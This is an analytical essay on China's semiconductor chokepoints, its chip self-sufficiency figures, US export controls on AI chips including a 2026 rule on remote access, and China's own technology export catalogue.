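In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper run under China's science ministry, published 35 articles on chokepoint technologies, meaning imports whose loss would disrupt Chinese industry. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* lists all 35, including lithography machines, microchips, chip design software and high-end photoresists.

An official digest of the series, which CSET translated as *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2020), describes the industry at the time. The best mass-produced chips were at 10 nanometres abroad and 28 in China, and the best Chinese lithography machine worked at 90 nanometres. In several fields, including computer systems and memory, Chinese-made chips reportedly had no market share. Some entries need to be read with care. For example, the headline of the entry on photoresists is about the semiconductor industry,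 but its evidence concerns the kind used in display screens.

CSET's study of the articles found that Chinese companies were responsible for many of these dependencies. They often bought important components from trusted foreign suppliers because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. Universities and research institutes also made breakthroughs that never became commercial products. A new Chinese supplier needs customers to test and improve its product but can't attract them until the product is reliable. The duty waivers could prolong this problem by making foreign goods cheaper.

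The articles are journalism from a state newspaper, and they predate the American controls that have since taken some foreign products off the market. But CSET's Ben Murphy wrote in the DigiChina forum that the gap between laboratories and companies was getting worse. His evidence is that the 15th Five-Year Plan devotes a whole chapter to the role of companies in innovation, while the previous plan had a single call to strengthen it. His reading of the leaders' concerns is reasonable, but the chapter is weak evidence of what is happening in laboratories. Testing AI chips with large models looks more useful than another instruction to buy Chinese, because it addresses buyers' doubts.

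### How much China makes at home

The research firm IC Insights estimated that chip production in China was worth 15.9% of the country's chip market in 2020. Chinese-owned companies' production was worth only 5.9% of the market. Foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, accounted for the other ten percentage points. A chip designed in Shenzhen and made in Taiwan counts towards neither figure, because both measure production in China.

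The relevant figure depends on the risk. A Samsung plant in China is a domestic source of chips if a shipping route is blocked, but ownership matters more if the concern is a foreign government giving orders to companies. Neither figure measures whether a factory could keep running without foreign machines, so even the 5.9% may overstate how much production was independently controllable.

Neither result can be fairly compared with the roadmap's much higher figure of 49% for 2020, because the roadmap committee was measuring something broader. It put the share at 41% in 2015, and Chinese production can hardly have shrunk to 15.9% of the market during five years of expansion. The committee's chart labels the same output figures "industry scale" and gives separate values for design and packaging, so the total probably adds together the revenue of designers, factories and packagers. On that method,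 a single chip can be counted several times. The 70% target in Made in China 2025 is even less comparable with the 15.9%, because it covers different products.

The IC Insights figures are now six years old. Chen puts the industry's sales at 756.2 billion yuan in 2019, and the NDRC puts them above 1.7 trillion in 2025. Sales more than doubled, but the self-sufficiency rate also depends on how fast demand grew and how many of the chips were exported.

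Broader assessments of Made in China 2025 are mixed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) concludes that China met or exceeded many of its ambitious goals across ten key technologies. Rhodium Group's *Was MIC25 Successful* (2025) finds that Chinese companies gained market share in every targeted sector, but that China still depends on foreign companies in a few areas where they kept their most advanced technology outside the country. It also finds that industrial upgrading sometimes increased China's demand for specialised imports. Chipmaking could easily follow that pattern, since a new factory that replaces imported chips may need imported machines.

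The official lists of indicators give no self-sufficiency rate for AI chips, and any estimate depends heavily on whether the analyst counts chips or compute. If a data centre has 60 Chinese chips and 40 foreign ones, and each foreign chip does three times as much work, Chinese chips make up 60% of the total by number but a third of the compute. The share produced in China is lower still if a foreign factory made some of the Chinese-designed chips.

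## How the documents bear on export controls for AI chips

Chinese planners can decide what to fund, but the US government strongly influences which foreign chips and machines Chinese companies can buy.

### What the United States restricts

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The equipment controls limit Chinese factories' ability to make substitutes for the restricted chips. BIS strengthened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

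In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system that would have covered AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The November 2026 rule also closed a large gap. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent time on Nvidia's top chips in data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere, Stanciuc reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). BIS says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wants to stop companies using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

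An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. BIS set the threshold at 12 million on its scale of processing performance. Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS now requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to customers with headquarters in the United States.

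The same rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and is generally steering them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). China's income tax rules give "key" design companies the same relief wherever their chips are made, so the rules did not discourage them from depending on foreign chipmakers.

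### Which chips Chinese companies can buy

The most powerful American chips remain off limits to China. The less powerful H200 needs approval from both the American and Chinese governments before it can enter mainland China.

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the period as six months. The figures include chips from AMD and Nvidia, and the approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

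In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong despite export approvals, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

One reason was that Beijing restricted purchases. Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that month that they could buy some H200s, but each had to apply and state how many it wanted and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to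 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia now says it is "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). An American licence for an H200 is therefore of little use to a Chinese buyer for now.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule and asked for talks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, but did not resolve the chip dispute, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

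### Did the controls cause the push for self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency. Chinese companies bought foreign chips because those chips were better, so if Washington blocks those sales, the companies will buy Chinese chips and fund their improvement. Defenders reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, so relaxing the controls wouldn't end the effort.

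Hanna Dohmen, a research analyst at CSET, accepts much of both arguments in her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025), in which she speaks for herself and not for CSET. She cites CSET's translation of Made in China 2025 for the strategy's ten industries and its milestones in 2025, 2035 and 2049, and traces the drive back to a 2006 national science plan.

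But before the controls, she says, the Chinese government was fighting commercial incentives. Chinese factories preferred foreign equipment, Chinese designers preferred plants in Taiwan and South Korea, and Chinese customers preferred Nvidia's chips. The controls took away some of those options and sent more money to Chinese suppliers, who could spend it on research. On this account, the two arguments are compatible, because the government could have wanted companies to use Chinese suppliers for years before the controls gave them a reason to.

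The dates of the translated documents are good evidence that the Chinese government wanted to rely more on domestic suppliers before the October 2022 export controls. The State Council set its 70% target for domestic components and materials in 2015, seven years earlier.

The 2020 policies are weaker evidence than they look, however. They came two years before the October 2022 controls, but the United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which meant exporters needed a licence to supply it with American technology. The supercomputer maker Sugon and the processor designer Hygon were added in June 2019, as Dohmen notes. By July 2020, Chinese officials had watched Washington restrict supplies to leading technology companies for more than a year, so we can't tell from the policies what those officials would have done without the restrictions.

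The effect of the controls is hard to isolate in the later documents. The Party called for "extraordinary measures" in October 2025, three years into the controls. The stronger language is plausibly a reaction to them, but it could also reflect the growing importance of AI, and the wording alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Neither kind of document measures results. If sales of Chinese AI chips tripled after 2022, nobody could work out from a 2015 plan whether they would have doubled without the controls. A better test would compare AI chips with older types of chip that got similar state support but that foreign companies could still sell freely in China. If Chinese suppliers gained customers much faster in AI chips, the controls would be a likely cause, though the comparison would need to account for demand for AI. Dohmen asked Congress to require BIS to plan for different scenarios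 before it issues new controls, and said the agency should regularly assess their effects on China's factories, equipment makers and AI companies. Those assessments would be far more useful on this question than another translated plan.

The H200 sales are a rough test of the defenders' argument. When Washington relaxed its rules for this one good chip, Beijing rationed it. Analysts told Feng, for *Game-changer?* (2026), that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in AI while staying focused on self-sufficiency. If the controls were all that kept the push for self-sufficiency going, Beijing would have had little reason to limit purchases.

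But Chinese officials made that choice after almost four years of controls, when they had good reason to expect that Washington might reverse its policy again. They were also concerned about cybersecurity. The episode suggests that relaxing the controls in 2026 didn't end the push, but it can't show what would have happened if BIS had never imposed them.

### How Dohmen's predictions have held up

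Almost two years have passed since Dohmen testified in February 2025, and the best supported of her predictions is that controls raise demand for Chinese products. In the AsiaOne story, people familiar with the plans of Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance say all three are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and is considering moving as much as half of its budget for them and related hardware. The sources are anonymous and the companies haven't settled the amounts, but the shift came within weeks of the new rule and the sources attribute it to the restrictions.

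Dohmen also expected China's demand for AI chips to exceed its production once companies had used up their stockpiles, which she thought would take a few years. Domestic production now can't keep pace with demand, according to the same sources. However, the latest shortage was brought on by the loss of chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which Dohmen didn't mention. She listed three sources of the American chips behind China's leading models: legal imports of weaker chips, stockpiles and illegal imports. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

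Her view that controls delay progress without preventing it looks right so far, at least about delay. The developer Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Another developer, Moonshot AI, warned that losing overseas compute could stretch its major release cycles from six months to more than a year. But development hasn't stopped, since Alibaba launched a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in the same week that the rule took effect. It will take years to find out whether Chinese companies catch up.

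She thought the equipment controls were probably working better than the chip controls, partly because Japan and the Netherlands had joined them, but I would treat that as unproven. Chinese factories could make 7-nanometre chips, but their yields (the share of chips that work) were far below industry standards, and they still relied heavily on foreign machines. The recent limits on expansion at SMIC, China's top foundry, fit her view, though the AsiaOne story doesn't give their cause. But the chip controls hurt China much more once BIS restricted remote access, so their earlier weakness may have come more from that loophole than from any inherent problem with controlling chips.

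### The case for tighter controls and for looser ones

Supporters of tighter controls can cite statements from the companies affected. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts in November 2026 that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Lau was giving investors bad news about his own company, which makes his account more credible, even though Chinese executives have a reason to complain about controls they want lifted. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told the Associated Press that Chinese AI companies remain "heavily dependent" on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

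The military argument is less settled. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found in its November 2026 annual report that China's military was trying to get around the controls to obtain advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons, while Chinese processors still lagged, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objects that BIS approved sales to companies the Pentagon links to China's military.

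Dohmen had told the commission that controls would do little to slow China's armed forces. She said that most current weapons use older chips, and that the military could largely meet its other needs with weaker chips imported legally, Chinese chips and smuggled chips. The commission's finding that the military is trying to smuggle chips suggests that Chinese chips alone aren't good enough for some of what it wants to do. But the finding doesn't refute Dohmen's argument, because the smuggling may well be succeeding.

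The case for looser controls is mostly about who gets the money. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick argued on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. For example, under Tencent's plans, half of 30 billion yuan, or 15 billion (about $2.2 billion), could go to suppliers such as Huawei and Enflame, a chipmaker Tencent backs, instead of Nvidia.

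Lutnick's argument fits rented chips better than exported ones. Beijing limited imports of the H200 to protect its own chip industry, so American sellers couldn't make the whole country dependent on it, however many licences they had. But Chinese developers were using large numbers of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and the restrictions there came from Washington.

A lot depends on whether Chinese chipmakers can use extra money to make more chips. If their factories are full, Tencent's 15 billion yuan will at first raise prices and profits more than output. The factories need machines to expand, and the equipment controls limit the supply. Someone who fears that chip controls are funding Huawei therefore has a good reason to want strict equipment controls, even while arguing for more chip sales. I find the case for tighter controls stronger for the next year or two, because the Chinese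 companies themselves expect to have less compute. The longer-term effect of sending so much money to Chinese chipmakers is much harder to predict.

### What the duty waivers suggest about dependence

The 2021 duty notice is more specific than the plans about where Chinese industry needed foreign help. Most of the waivers cover only goods without an adequate Chinese version, so they are a rough guide to what China lacked. The waivers for Chinese makers of photoresists, masks and large silicon wafers suggest that dependence went at least one step further up the supply chain. A chip factory could switch to a Chinese photoresist and still lose its supply if a foreign company stopped selling the ingredients. The waivers for spare parts also point to continuing dependence, because a factory needs parts to keep the foreign machines it already owns running.

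All this is evidence about 2021. Chinese suppliers may have made progress since then even though the waivers are still in force, because ministries can take goods off the list without ending the scheme. The notice also gives no quantities, so readers can't tell from it whether every factory uses a material daily or a single plant orders it once a year.

Duty-free status is even weaker evidence of dependence for machines, which can qualify despite having an adequate Chinese alternative. To judge dependence today, an analyst would need the current list of goods, recent import figures and a rough estimate of how long factories could run on their stocks.

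### China's own controls on technology exports

China also restricts exports, and the catalogue that CSET (2023) excerpted covers technology, such as designs and manufacturing methods, that Chinese companies may not freely send abroad. The first two digits of each entry's code give the year in which officials first proposed the control, and the final letter is J for prohibited or X for restricted. For example, 054001J is a prohibition first proposed in 2005 and in force since 2008. The ministries don't explain the difference between the two categories, but CSET's translator presumes that companies can never export a prohibited technology but can ask the government for permission to export a restricted one.

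| Status in September 2023 | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| In the catalogue since 2008 | Methods of making radiation-resistant chips | Methods of making certain radio-frequency parts, motion sensors and power devices |
| Added in August 2020 | None in the excerpt | Design of encryption chips; key technology for deep-ultraviolet lasers based on a Chinese-developed crystal; parts of BeiDou satellite navigation, including specialised chips |
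| Proposed in December 2022, not in force | None in the excerpt | Methods of making silicon wafers for solar panels; changes to an existing entry on growing artificial crystals |

The control proposed in the solar entry covered silicon wafers for solar panels. Chips are also made on silicon wafers, but the control was not aimed at those, so it isn't evidence of a Chinese plan to withhold chipmaking technology.

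The ministries published a revised catalogue on 21 December 2023, three and a half months after CSET translated the version it replaced. To find out whether a particular proposal became law, readers would need to check the Chinese text of the revision and any later amendments.

The catalogue's chip entries in force in 2023 mix military-sensitive technology with specialities that Chinese researchers developed themselves. None covers the design or manufacture of AI chips. The commerce ministry, which threatened countermeasures in November 2026, is one of the two bodies responsible for the catalogue, but these entries alone would let it withhold very little that American AI companies need.
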